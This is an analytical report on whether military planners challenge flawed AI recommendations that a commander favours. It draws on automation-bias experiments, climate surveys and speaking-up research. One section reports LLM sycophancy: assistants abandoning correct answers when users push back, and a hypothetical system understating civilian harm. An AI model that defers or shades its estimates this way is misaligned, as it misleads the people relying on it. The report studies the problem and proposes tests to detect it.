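The Pentagon has a stricter rule for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since September 8, 2026, that classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to anything critical for safety or security, and teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. A similar rule for planning would make it somebody's job to check the bridge. It would help less with telling the commander about a problem, because it would be modeled on software work, where rejecting code seldom means contradicting a colonel in front of the staff.

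### Contradicting the machine and the commander

An objection to a machine's recommendation may lose credibility even with a fair-minded commander. Suppose the system recommends an unworkable plan one time in twenty. A major on the staff objects to eight in ten unworkable plans and, by mistake, to one in ten sound ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are unworkable and the major objects to 40 of them. The other 950 are sound and the major objects to 95. Only 40 of the 135 objections, or about 30 per cent, are then right.

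| Unworkable recommendations | Sound plans the major objects to by mistake | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 30% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 81% |

In the first two rows the major is equally good at spotting problems, but the system has improved, so a sensible commander has less reason to believe the objection. A better tool can therefore lower p even if the commander's character doesn't change. The last row shows one remedy, which is to object on grounds that are rarely mistaken. An engineer can confirm that "the rating for this bridge is out of date", whereas the commander has to weigh "B feels too risky" against the machine's record. The figures are invented, and they assume that the major is as good at spotting a good system's rare errors as a bad system's common ones.

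Social pressure may add to this. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) set three people against one, with seniors in the majority and a junior in the minority. The study used that ratio because earlier experiments had found that the pressure to conform rises substantially with up to three opponents and then levels off. If a machine counts as one more opponent, it would add the most pressure when the major faces only the commander and a deputy, and little in a cell where eleven colleagues already seem to agree. But a machine that people regard as an expert might add more pressure than one extra person, even in a large cell.

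In that experiment, the AI helped the junior by supplying counterarguments or by rewording the junior's view and posting it. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) tested whether a robot could even out discussions between superiors and subordinates. The superiors talked more in every condition, and the differences between the robot's modes narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither experiment had a machine recommend the option that the senior person already favoured, so neither measured the major's situation. The evidence that such a machine makes dissent harder is indirect.

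### Reasoning the major cannot see

If a human planner had recommended B, the major could ask why. An AI system may combine many steps into one recommendation, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways think such a recommendation is hard to verify independently under time pressure. One belief that keeps employees quiet is that nobody should speak without solid data, which is harder to have about an argument they haven't seen.

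They propose that AI systems keep a human-readable record of their reasoning. This would help the major only if the record were accurate and short enough to read before the briefing. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or require too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

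The major could object without following the machine's reasoning, knowing only which bridge rating the system used and when an engineer last confirmed it. A list of the main inputs with their dates would expose this error faster than a long explanation of how the system compared three plans. Such a list would help less with an error of judgement, such as underrating the enemy's reserves. None of the evidence here measures whether seeing the reasoning makes subordinates more willing to object to a superior, so the case for showing it rests on helping staff notice errors.

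### Blame for overriding the system

Suppose the commander accepts the objection and moves the column to another crossing, where the enemy ambushes it. The staff will remember who asked for the change, and the system's log will show that it recommended B. If the column gets across safely, nobody learns that the first bridge would have failed. The objector risks blame for being wrong and gets little credit for being right. The same is true without AI, but a logged recommendation gives critics a written alternative to point to.

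People blame harmful action more than equally harmful inaction, according to a 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, cited by Kahn and colleagues. Overriding a system is likely to look like action, and following it like inaction. Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Army's Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, made a similar argument about commanders in an article for the Modern War Institute. A commander who trusts their own judgement and is wrong may look negligent, whereas one who follows the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. Hay gave no data on how the Army assigns blame.

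More direct evidence comes from medicine. In a randomised study published in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a finding on a scan. Jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist when an AI system had flagged the finding than when the AI had missed it too. The study supports the idea that contradicting a correct AI increases blame, but it doesn't show how much a commander would hold a mistaken objection against a subordinate. Jurors deciding a malpractice claim may judge differently from a promotion board, and a radiologist makes the decision personally, whereas the major only advises.

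If following the AI protects the commander, as Hay argues, a recorded objection removes some of that protection, because the commander can no longer claim to have been unaware of a problem. A commander who thinks this way may resent a written objection more than a spoken one. The same record protects the major if the bridge fails. The form's designers should expect it to change the incentives for both commanders and objecting officers, and q could rise for the officers who fill it in.

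### When the machine agrees with the commander

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list it among the failures that experimenters have observed in advanced models. They give the example of a system that understates civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission, but they have no data from military planning.

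The best-known experiments are in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which tested five AI assistants. The assistants gave a text more favourable feedback when the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. Developers have since replaced these models, so how often a current planning tool defers to its user in this way needs to be measured.

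Sycophancy matters to dissent because the staff may mistake the machine's agreement for independent support. Suppose the commander has a 60 per cent chance of being right about B, and an independent system that judges such plans correctly 80 per cent of the time also endorses it. The chance that B is right then rises to about 86 per cent. If the system returns whatever the commander favours, the chance stays at 60 per cent. If it copies the commander half the time and judges independently otherwise, its endorsement raises the chance to about 69 per cent. In all three cases, the major sees the same recommendation on the screen and the same apparent two-to-one vote.

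The commander's preference can reach the system without anyone intending it. The 101st Airborne's plans officer talked through the operation while a tool transcribed it, a sensible way to draft an order. But if a staff then asked a system with access to that transcript to choose the best plan, its input would already contain the preferred answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that operators more readily accept outputs that match their expectations. A commander who already favours a plan is therefore less likely to look for flaws when the system recommends it.

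A staff can easily test whether the commander's preference is influencing the recommendation. One officer gives the system the facts without any sign of that preference, and another gives it the same facts but adds that the commander favours plan A. If the recommendation follows the stated preference, the major can report that to the commander, and nobody has to argue about the commander's judgement. The staff should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A stable answer does not prove that plan B is sound, since the system would use the outdated bridge rating every time.

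### Willingness to use AI and willingness to contradict it

*Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent study, measured whether psychological safety predicts AI use, not whether it helps staff dissent from AI recommendations. It surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm, of whom 55.7 per cent used AI tools in their regular work. Each additional point on the psychological safety scale went with 30 per cent higher odds of using AI, equivalent to a rise from 56 to about 62 per cent of a group. A point is a large difference, because individual scores typically lay only about 0.6 from the average. Among AI users, psychological safety did not significantly predict how often they used it or how long they had been using it.

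The survey covered one firm at one point in time, and employees reported their own behaviour. People who already felt comfortable with AI may have rated their teams as psychologically safer. Most of the researchers work in industry. The survey included no questions about disagreeing with an AI system. The safety scale has an item about team members raising concerns over plans, but the researchers used it as part of the predictor and did not measure it as an outcome.

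Using AI and contradicting it carry different social risks. A consultant who tries a new tool risks looking incompetent, and a psychologically safe team reduces that risk. In a headquarters whose commander has promoted the tool, an officer who uses it is doing what the commander wants, but one who says its recommendation is wrong risks looking disloyal or behind the times. Widespread use therefore doesn't show that staff would challenge the tool. It could even hide a poor climate for speaking up, if staff use the tool because they are afraid to refuse.

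### Whether officers notice the error

Many errors draw no objection because nobody notices them, and studies of automation bias examine this problem. Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experimental test of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at West Point to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared these cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

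Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong. They measured errors only for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

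| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| AI rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. This counts against the fear that young officers will accept any AI recommendation. The difference remained after the adjustment for practice scores, which matters because the public's practice score was close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

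Kahn and colleagues call the failure to follow correct advice algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The 44.4 per cent figure probably overstates it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 easy rounds should have included AI advice, which is close to the 516 counted. The figure therefore appears to cover all of these rounds, including those in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as averse.

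A rough reconstruction gives a different result. About 258 of the 516 rounds should have had correct advice, and cadets changed their answer in about 29 of them. If their first answers were right as often as in practice, they needed to change about 59 times, so they took good advice about half the times they needed it. In the other 258 rounds, they would have started with the right answer about 199 times, and bad advice led them to abandon it 20 times, or one time in ten. These estimates could be well off, since the practice rounds had no time limit. The researchers say that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

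Some reluctance to follow correct advice probably remains, and it can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system. A dissent procedure will therefore also draw objections to sound recommendations. Commanders who want staff to keep speaking up have to reject these objections without punishing the people who raise them.

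The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and they hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration. But in their experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one, because the researchers had assigned the errors at random. A commander who assures the staff that a tool has passed thorough testing may therefore make them more willing to accept its mistakes.

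West Point teaches cadets about AI, and the researchers think this training may explain the difference. They did not test this, since cadets were not randomly assigned to receive the training. The comparison also spans three years in which public familiarity with AI grew. Most important for dissent, each cadet answered alone and could reject the machine's advice by clicking a button. No commander had favoured that advice, and a cadet who kept a correct answer did not have to tell anyone. The study is evidence that future officers can notice a machine's errors when the evidence is in front of them. It did not test whether serving staff officers would notice an old bridge rating inside a long plan, or mention it.

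Other research suggests that mistakes get harder to notice as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A headquarters may check its AI carefully in the first month, when the AI makes obvious mistakes, and stop checking by the time mistakes are rare.

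Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used either a paper checklist or an electronic one with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic checklist followed them more often and talked less before deciding. They may have kept doubts to themselves, or they may have trusted the cues and seen no problem. How much people talk does not show which happened.

### Unnoticed and unspoken errors

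A commander hears about an error only if someone notices it and then speaks. For one officer, the chance is

P(commander hears) = P(officer notices) × P(officer speaks, having noticed)

The figures in the table are invented, but they show why improving only one of the two has limited effect.

| Situation | Notices | Speaks, having noticed | Commander hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 50% | 40% | 20% |
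| Better checking of AI output | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Less fear and futility | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Both | 90% | 80% | 72% |

Training in the limits of AI, time to check, dated inputs and independent verification all help officers notice errors in a recommendation. They do little for an officer who already knows that the bridge cannot take the load, who needs a commander who listens and protection from reprisal. Neither of those helps a colleague who never looked at the bridge's rating. The Political Declaration's clause on training and the new American curriculum both address noticing errors, so a headquarters that complied fully with them could still have a major who knows about the bridge and says nothing.

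When no one objects to an AI recommendation, the commander cannot tell from the silence alone whether officers missed an error or noticed it and said nothing. A rise in objections after a course on automation bias is also ambiguous, because officers may be noticing more errors, or the course may have signalled that the commander now wants to hear about them. Planting an error distinguishes the two failures only if someone privately asks the officers afterwards what they saw.

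The separation is not always clean, because fear and futility can also stop people from looking. Checking the bridge means calling the engineers, which may reveal to the rest of the cell that the major doubts the commander's plan. An officer who expects an objection to change nothing also has little reason to spend an hour on the call. In a planted-error exercise, an officer who never followed up a vague suspicion would truthfully report having noticed nothing. The headquarters might then order more AI training, even though the officer stopped checking because of how the commander treated earlier objections. Interviewers should therefore also ask whether anyone had a doubt they decided not to pursue, and why.

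## Measuring whether staff expect to be punished

A headquarters that is still choosing a procedure needs to know what officers expect to happen when they object, and interviews after a planted error come too late for that. The usual method is a questionnaire. Edmondson's seven questions are the standard measure of psychological safety in a team. The American armed forces also have a climate survey, which more than a million people take each year according to the Pentagon's Office of People Analytics. Neither includes a question about opposing a plan.

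### Edmondson's seven questions

Edmondson's 1999 scale has seven statements about "this team", which members rate from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Four statements describe a safe team and three an unsafe one. The assessor subtracts each answer to the unsafe three from 8, so that a higher number always means more safety, and then averages all seven. The table shows this calculation for an invented intelligence captain in a neighbouring planning cell, who gets on well with colleagues but is wary of the commander.

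| Statement, paraphrased | Captain's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates often hold a mistake against you | 5 | 3 |
| Members can bring up problems and tough issues | 4 | 4 |
| People sometimes reject others for being different | 2 | 6 |
| It is safe to take a risk on this team | 3 | 3 |
| It is difficult to ask teammates for help | 2 | 6 |
| Nobody would deliberately undermine my efforts | 6 | 6 |
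| Teammates value and use my skills | 6 | 6 |
| Average | | 4.9 |

The captain's score of 4.9 is only a little below the 5.25 average for Edmondson's teams, so it would not attract attention. But the captain's answers to the three statements closest to dissent, on mistakes, tough issues and risk, average only 3.3. The answers to the other four, on help, acceptance and respect among colleagues, raise the score. An assessor should average those three separately, though an average of three answers is less reliable than an average of seven.

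The words "this team" also leave it unclear whether the commander is included, so the form should define the term. Ideally, officers could answer the questions twice, once about their colleagues and once about the cell when the commander is in the room. The gap between the two scores would be a rough measure of the speaking-up climate. Because this changes a tested instrument, a headquarters should compare the results only with its own earlier ones.

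### Two cells with the same average

Because psychological safety is a shared belief, an average describes a team only if its members roughly agree, and researchers check this before they combine the answers. If they have many teams, they can compare the differences between teams with the differences inside them, as Edmondson did. An assessor with a single cell can instead compare its disagreement with that of people who answer at random:

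agreement = 1 − s² / 4

Here s² is the variance of the members' scores, which measures how widely they spread around the mean, and 4 is the variance expected if people chose among the seven answers at random. Complete agreement gives 1, and researchers commonly want at least .70. For questionnaires with several items, they often use a second version of the index, which rises with the number of items.

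In the invented planning cell, ten members score 6 out of 7 and two score 2. The table compares this cell with two others, assuming each member gives the same score on all seven items.

| Cell of twelve | Mean | Agreement, simple index | Agreement, seven-item version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten score 6, two score 2 | 5.3 | .39 | .82 |
| Eight score 5, four score 6 | 5.3 | .94 | .99 |
| Ten score 6, two do not answer | 6.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

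Both cells have the same mean, slightly above that of Edmondson's average team. Everybody in the second cell is fairly comfortable, but two members of the first do not feel safe at all. The simple index indicates that their answers should not be averaged with the others. The first cell still passes the usual threshold on the seven-item version, so an assessor could apply an accepted check and report that the cell is healthy. It is safer to look at the individual scores as well.

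Suppose the two low scorers are the logistics major and an engineer who also knows about the bridge. The other ten may feel safe because they have never had a reason to disagree with the commander. If so, they are guessing about a situation the two have faced. An objection often depends on something only one or two officers know, so the lowest scores can be more useful than the mean. Low scores can also come from a personal grievance, and an assessor needs to talk to people to tell the difference.

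The last row is the most misleading, because the cell gets the best score of the three when its two frightened officers leave the form blank. Every mean should therefore come with the number of people who answered and the number who could have answered.

### The American climate survey

The Defense Organizational Climate Survey began in 1990 as the Military Equal Opportunity Climate Survey, and much of it still concerns discrimination, harassment and well-being. Members rate statements about their leaders on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The Department of Defense's *2025 DEOCS Questions by Factor* (2025) includes four statements relevant to objecting. In the terms used earlier, p is the chance that the superior acts on an objection and q is the chance of a penalty.

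| Statement, paraphrased | Whom it concerns | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| I would not face reprisal if I went to them with concerns | Immediate supervisor | q |
| They ignore input from people they disagree with | Immediate supervisor | p |
| They listen to what I have to say | Immediate supervisor | p |
| They do not address problems that people raise | Unit commander | p |

The survey thus covers both fear and futility, but it covers fear of reprisal only from the immediate supervisor. A staff major usually works for a section chief or an executive officer. If the commander favours plan B, the major could truthfully report no fear of reprisal from the supervisor and still be afraid to speak at the briefing. The Pentagon already has suitable wording in the service academies' version, which extends the reprisal question to the officers who command a cadet's company or squadron.

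The word "concerns" is also broad. Respondents may think of harassment, leave or a broken heater, and may picture a private conversation. None of the statements is about telling a superior in front of others that a plan will fail.

The 2025 survey is in one respect less useful for this purpose than its predecessor. It omits two statements from the Department of Defense's *2024 DEOCS 5.1 Modified Survey Instrument & Survey Module Content (WEO)* (2024), one on whether members build on each other's ideas when making decisions and one on whether communication goes up and down the chain of command. The questions on reprisal and ignored input are unchanged. In March 2025 the Department of the Air Force told its offices, in *Additional Guidance for Implementation of Command Climate Assessment Activities* (2025), to use revised surveys without "diversity, equity, and inclusion" or "gender ideology"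 elements, to comply with that January's executive orders. The 2024 form classed both omitted statements under inclusion, which is probably why they were removed, although the Air Force memo does not list individual questions.

Comparing results across years requires checking the questions themselves, because the survey's version number doesn't reliably show whether they changed. In August 2025 the U.S. Army's *Army seeks candid unit level feedback with newly launched climate survey campaign* (2025) described version 5.1 as recently introduced, but the 2024 form already had that number. The Marine Corps' *2026 Annual Defense Organizational Climate Survey (DEOCS)* (2026) sets a survey window of August 1 to November 30 and mentions no new questions.

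Commanders can also run a shorter pulse survey, choosing up to 15 closed questions from the 499 in the Department of Defense's *Defense Organizational Climate Pulse (DOCP) Survey Question Bank* (2026). The question closest to dissent is "If I disagree with my supervisor, I am disrespected." Another is about doing what one thinks is right even if leaders criticise it, which is close to the duty term in the earlier model. The bank also includes both statements that the main survey no longer includes. None of the 499 questions is about contradicting a plan or an AI recommendation.

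The rules for the pulse survey make it hard to use on a planning cell. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Organizational Climate Pulse (DOCP) Survey* (2026), a unit needs at least 16 people, so a cell of twelve cannot run its own. It can join a larger unit's survey as a subgroup and get separate results if at least five members respond. Nobody may take the pulse survey more than once a year, and it may not run within 90 days of the main survey. A headquarters that wanted to ask the same questions three months after introducing a procedure would need a survey of its own.

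### The British study of major projects

The most relevant study inside a defence ministry is the Ministry of Defence's *Psychological safety in MOD major projects* (2022). PA Consulting carried it out with Edmondson's support, using her measure. Researchers interviewed senior responsible owners, who are accountable for whole projects, and project directors from 12 major projects. A further 244 team members completed a survey, and officials discussed the findings in workshops.

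The researchers found the projects more psychologically safe than unsafe. Of the respondents, 82.8 per cent disagreed with one of Edmondson's seven statements, that it was difficult to ask teammates for help. Respondents were least comfortable taking risks. Safety was often good within a team, but relationships between teams, projects and ranks were "much more challenging".

Leaders' behaviour had the strongest influence on psychological safety, followed by clear direction. Together they accounted for about half the variation in safety scores. The researchers suggest that leaders mattered more than in other workplaces because of the ministry's hierarchy. Safety accounted for 37.5 per cent of the variation in ratings of team performance. If safety was the only predictor, that corresponds to a correlation of about .61. However, team members supplied both sets of ratings, which tends to inflate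 a correlation. The ministry published no response rate.

Some of the people with the least psychological safety were near the top. Project leaders described a lack of power to act, no culture of challenge, and funding cuts that left their targets unchanged. The researchers also found some evidence of learned helplessness, a lasting sense of powerlessness that resembles futility. They thought some leaders kept their own teams safe by absorbing pressure from above, and doubted that this could last. A headquarters therefore has reason to ask whether its commander feels able to object to the headquarters above. A commander who can't get an order changed has less reason to welcome staff objections that would require changing it.

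Like a planning cell, a project team has specialists, a rank structure and a senior person who answers for the result. But a project can last for decades, so its members have time to learn how their leader reacts and to come back to a problem next month. A planning cell may have only hours, and some of its officers may have joined from elsewhere that week. The study is decent evidence that people in a defence organisation can feel safe with colleagues yet have difficulty across ranks, but weak evidence about how many staff officers would object to a commander's plan, which the published findings don't cover.

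### Who answers, and how frankly

Some frightened staff answer questionnaires about fear honestly, as did the 31 per cent of Air Force Materiel Command respondents who said they expected reprisal. Others will leave the questions blank or choose a safe middle answer, so the measured level of fear is better treated as a minimum.

The Office of People Analytics' *Frequently Asked Questions* for the American survey says that nobody in the unit can identify a person's answers, and the office does not report results for groups of fewer than five. But the survey is confidential rather than anonymous, because an administrator in the unit supplies a list of names and respondents must match it to take the survey. The Army's announcement correctly called the survey "100% confidential", but a copy on Joint Base San Antonio's website calls it "100% anonymous". The chain of command receives written comments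 unedited once 16 people have responded, so a comment about a bridge rating would identify the logistics major.

Recent changes to the rules on anonymous complaints may add to the suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Army scraps anonymous harassment complaints after Hegseth protests weaponization* reports that the Army has moved to end anonymous harassment complaints, and Task & Purpose's *Navy limits anonymous complaints for harassment and discrimination* describes similar limits in the Navy and Marine Corps. These rules do not apply to the climate survey, but an officer deciding how frank to be may not make that distinction.

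In small groups, detailed results make individuals easier to identify. The average for the invented cell hides its two frightened members, but the individual scores could expose them, because a commander who sees two 2s among twelve officers will probably think of the last two who argued. Someone outside the headquarters should therefore hold the individual answers and give the commander only the conclusions. Merging cells protects people better but hides the differences between cells. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine (*Secret Errors Kill*, 2001) that such differences belong to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people. Pulkkinen's *Make Your Voice Heard* (2026) explains that the Coast Guard makes units of fewer than 35 report as part of a parent unit, so a cell there has to ask to appear as a subgroup.

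A coin toss can protect staff who are afraid to say that they expect to be punished for dissent. Each officer tosses a coin privately, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but the total can still be used to estimate how many people expect punishment. If 40 people in a headquarters of 240 expect it, about 140 will answer "yes", compared with 120 if nobody does, and chance typically moves the total by about 8 either way. In a cell of twelve with two frightened members, the expected totals are 7 and 6, and chance typically moves them by nearly 2. The method therefore works for a whole headquarters but not for a single cell.

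Rank also distorts the result, as the Army's leadership surveys suggested. The British study's most confident description of safety, "at a high level", came from Air Vice Marshal Lincoln Taylor, who sponsored the research. He may well have been right about his programme, but staff who disagreed with him would have had to contradict an air vice-marshal. If 15 supervisors in a headquarters average 6.2 and the other 45 staff average 4.6, the overall mean is 5.0, which fits neither group. The pulse survey can report supervisors and others separately, but only if each group has at least five respondents, so a cell with three supervisors and nine others would get no breakdown.

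### When more reported errors are good news

An assessor who distrusts questionnaires may prefer a count, such as the number of problems staff raised last year. Edmondson's 1990s hospital study, the source of the nurses' remarks quoted earlier, shows how such a count can mislead. Harvard researchers were measuring errors in giving drugs to hospital patients. Trained nurses visited the wards daily to ask staff to report errors, and also checked patients' records. Edmondson measured how well each unit worked as a team and compared this with its error rate.

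In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight units and found more detected errors where members thought better of their nurse manager and their unit. She had expected units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units apparently made more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

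Edmondson then brought in a second researcher, who interviewed and observed staff in the eight units without knowing her results or hypotheses. In some units the nurse managers were authoritarian, and Harvard Magazine describes a nurse who felt treated like a naughty toddler after making a mistake. More open managers often wore scrubs instead of business suits and discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depended on how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them. She thought willingness might be the larger influence where errors have serious consequences.

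If one unit makes 20 errors and 80 per cent come to light, its record shows 16. If another makes 30 and 10 per cent come to light, its record shows 3, so it looks about five times safer than the first even though it made more errors.

The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson arrived at her explanation after the data had contradicted her first one. Nobody knew the true number of errors, so the better-led units may have made more of them, for instance because they had sicker patients. The second researcher did not know the results, so he was less likely to have been swayed by what Edmondson hoped for, but this does not rule out such differences between the units.

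The number of objections logged under a dissent procedure is also hard to interpret. If staff raised two objections a month before the headquarters adopted the procedure and eight a month afterwards, they may have become more willing to speak or better at checking, or a new AI tool may be producing worse plans. Commanders can also distort the count. They have a reason to discourage objections if their superiors treat a low count as a sign of good planning, and they can ask for trivial objections if they must show a high one.

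An assessor needs a separate estimate of how many errors there were. Outside reviewers could check a sample of last year's plans and list the serious errors that staff could have known about at the time. If they find ten, and staff had raised three of them before the decision, the share raised is 30 per cent. A rise in that share is much better evidence than a rise in the number of errors raised, although the share still depends on both whether staff noticed the errors and whether they spoke up.

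### Draft questions about an AI recommendation

The existing surveys don't cover this situation, so a headquarters has to write its own questions. The three drafts below are untested. Officers would rate each from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate).

1. If I told the commander that a plan recommended by the AI system was wrong, and the commander already favoured that plan, the commander would hold it against me.
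2. If I showed the commander a factual error behind an AI recommendation that the commander favoured, the commander would reconsider the plan.
3. Most officers in this cell would keep quiet at a briefing if they doubted an AI recommendation that the commander favoured.

The first item is about fear and the second is about futility, so the assessor should not average their scores. An officer who answers 2 to both expects that dissenting would bring no punishment but also have no effect. The third item is about other officers because people may describe a colleague's fear more readily than admit their own. The risk is that officers will all report that their colleagues stay silent when none of them has seen it happen.

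To find out whether the AI makes a difference, the assessor can also ask each question with "the operations section" in place of "the AI system". If the answers are the same, the problem is the commander, and training on AI will not solve it. If the answers are worse for the AI system, officers may think that the commander trusts it too much, or that they can't argue with reasoning they can't see. The assessor should vary the order of the two versions because people tend to repeat their first answer.

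Before using the questions, the assessor should try them on a few officers from another headquarters and ask what situation each one had in mind. An officer who pictured a typing error in a draft order did not answer the intended question. The assessor should also check whether people who say they would object actually do so, which is harder. If the questions pass both tests, the assessor can submit them to the Office of People Analytics at any time of year through its *DEOCS & DOCP Survey Content Recommendations* form. The office reviews proposals for the main survey in the fall and those for the pulse survey in the spring.

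## Training juniors to speak and commanders to listen

When officers in a planning cell expect trouble for objecting, a headquarters can teach them how to raise problems or change how the commander responds when they do. Hospitals have tried both more often than armies have, because nurses and junior doctors sometimes see a senior colleague about to make a mistake. In the hospital studies, training juniors alone has produced little reliable change in their behaviour. In the few randomised tests of how the senior person behaves, that behaviour has made a difference, though none of those tests took place in a military headquarters.

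### Scripts for challenging a superior

Training for juniors often teaches a set form of words. The best known is the two-challenge rule. In *Video Transcript: The Two Challenge Rule*, Oren Guttman, a physician who co-directed an anaesthesia simulation team in Texas, traces it to an army aviation manual. He explains that a crew member who sees an unsafe action says so, and says so again if nobody responds. If there is still no response, the crew member may take over the other person's critical duties to save the aircraft.

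The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality teaches a hospital version in *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*. A nurse or doctor whose concern gets no response must voice it at least twice. If the outcome is still unacceptable, they go to a supervisor, or further up the chain if necessary, and tell the whole team that they have asked for more input. The person they challenge must acknowledge the concern.

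AHRQ's *Tool: CUS* describes a companion script in which the speaker first states a concern, then explains why they are uncomfortable, and finally calls the matter a safety issue if nobody has resolved it. The major might say, "I'm concerned that plan B relies on an old bridge rating. I'm uncomfortable sending loaded trucks across on that basis." If that did not resolve the matter, the major would add, "This is a safety issue for the column." Each step makes it clearer how serious the problem is, so a commander who knows the script is unlikely to mistake the last one for a passing remark.

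In the cost model, a script might lower q, the chance of a penalty, because the commander can treat it as routine instead of as a personal attack. That only works if the commander also knows the script. AHRQ describes both scripts as two-way interactions, so teaching them only to majors leaves out the commander's part.

The rule also works differently in a headquarters than in a cockpit. After the second challenge, a co-pilot can take the controls, but a major can only go over the commander's head, which many employees believe nobody should do. Guttman calls the hospital version a nuclear option for similar reasons, and thinks people will be less likely to use it unless hospital policies protect them from retribution. AHRQ advises keeping it for cases with a high risk of harm. A column stranded at a river would qualify, but a disagreement over how the staff scored plan B for simplicity would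 not.

### Two tests of the training

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught anaesthetists in training the two-challenge rule and found that they spoke up better in simulated cases after the teaching than before it. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) report in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* that the researchers had expected much higher scores, because they had told the trainees there would be opportunities to practise.

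Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, ran a stricter test between 2008 and 2011, during a compulsory crisis management course for practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. All 71 participants attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up and took part in a simulated operation. The researchers randomly assigned 35 to attend the workshop before the operation and 36, the control group, to attend it afterwards. During the operation, three staged events gave each anaesthetist a reason to challenge a surgeon, a circulating nurse (who fetches equipment and keeps records) and a fellow anaesthetist. The researchers then analysed videos of the participants' behaviour.

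Trained and untrained anaesthetists did not differ significantly in speaking up in any of the three events. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only 25 per cent of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist. That colleague was a peer, so a large difference in rank cannot fully explain why people stay silent.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results:

- Trainees expect people to teach them how to behave, while practising anaesthetists have had years to settle into habits.
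- Pian-Smith and colleagues had no separate control group. People usually do better at a second simulation than at a first, and these people knew what the teachers were looking for.
- The Boston workshop lasted less than an hour.

The Boston study's design makes it the better evidence about the effect of the training, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect. If 25 per cent of untrained anaesthetists speak up, a study with about 35 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement only if training raised the share to about 56 per cent. It would miss a rise to 40 per cent about seven times out of ten. The result is therefore evidence against large gains from a short workshop, but modest gains remain possible.

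In discussions after the operation, participants most often said they had been held back by uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience, and the repercussions they expected. Only the last is plainly about punishment. A script does little to resolve uncertainty, since a major who is unsure of the bridge rating needs an engineer more than a script. Participants did list a "speaking-up rubric" among the things that helped, along with a second opinion and certainty about the consequences of speaking up. People can therefore value a script without behaving differently after learning it.

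### What residents do when a supervisor is wrong

An officer's objection may also be too weak for the commander to recognise. In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) studied how this happens. They put eight residents, who are doctors in specialist training, through a simulated birth in Ottawa. The baby's heart trace called for an urgent caesarean section, but the supervising physician did nothing. The residents did not know that the physician had been told to do this. A researcher then interviewed each resident for 30 to 45 minutes.

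Residents described three ways of dealing with the supervisor:

- In what the researchers call messaging, they reported the clinical facts without trying to change the decision.
- Others interpreted the facts for the supervisor, choosing words that might lead to the right conclusion without saying that the supervisor was wrong. One avoided phrases as explicit as "this baby might die".
- Some advocated, saying openly that the operation had to happen, and a few described being ready to move the patient themselves.

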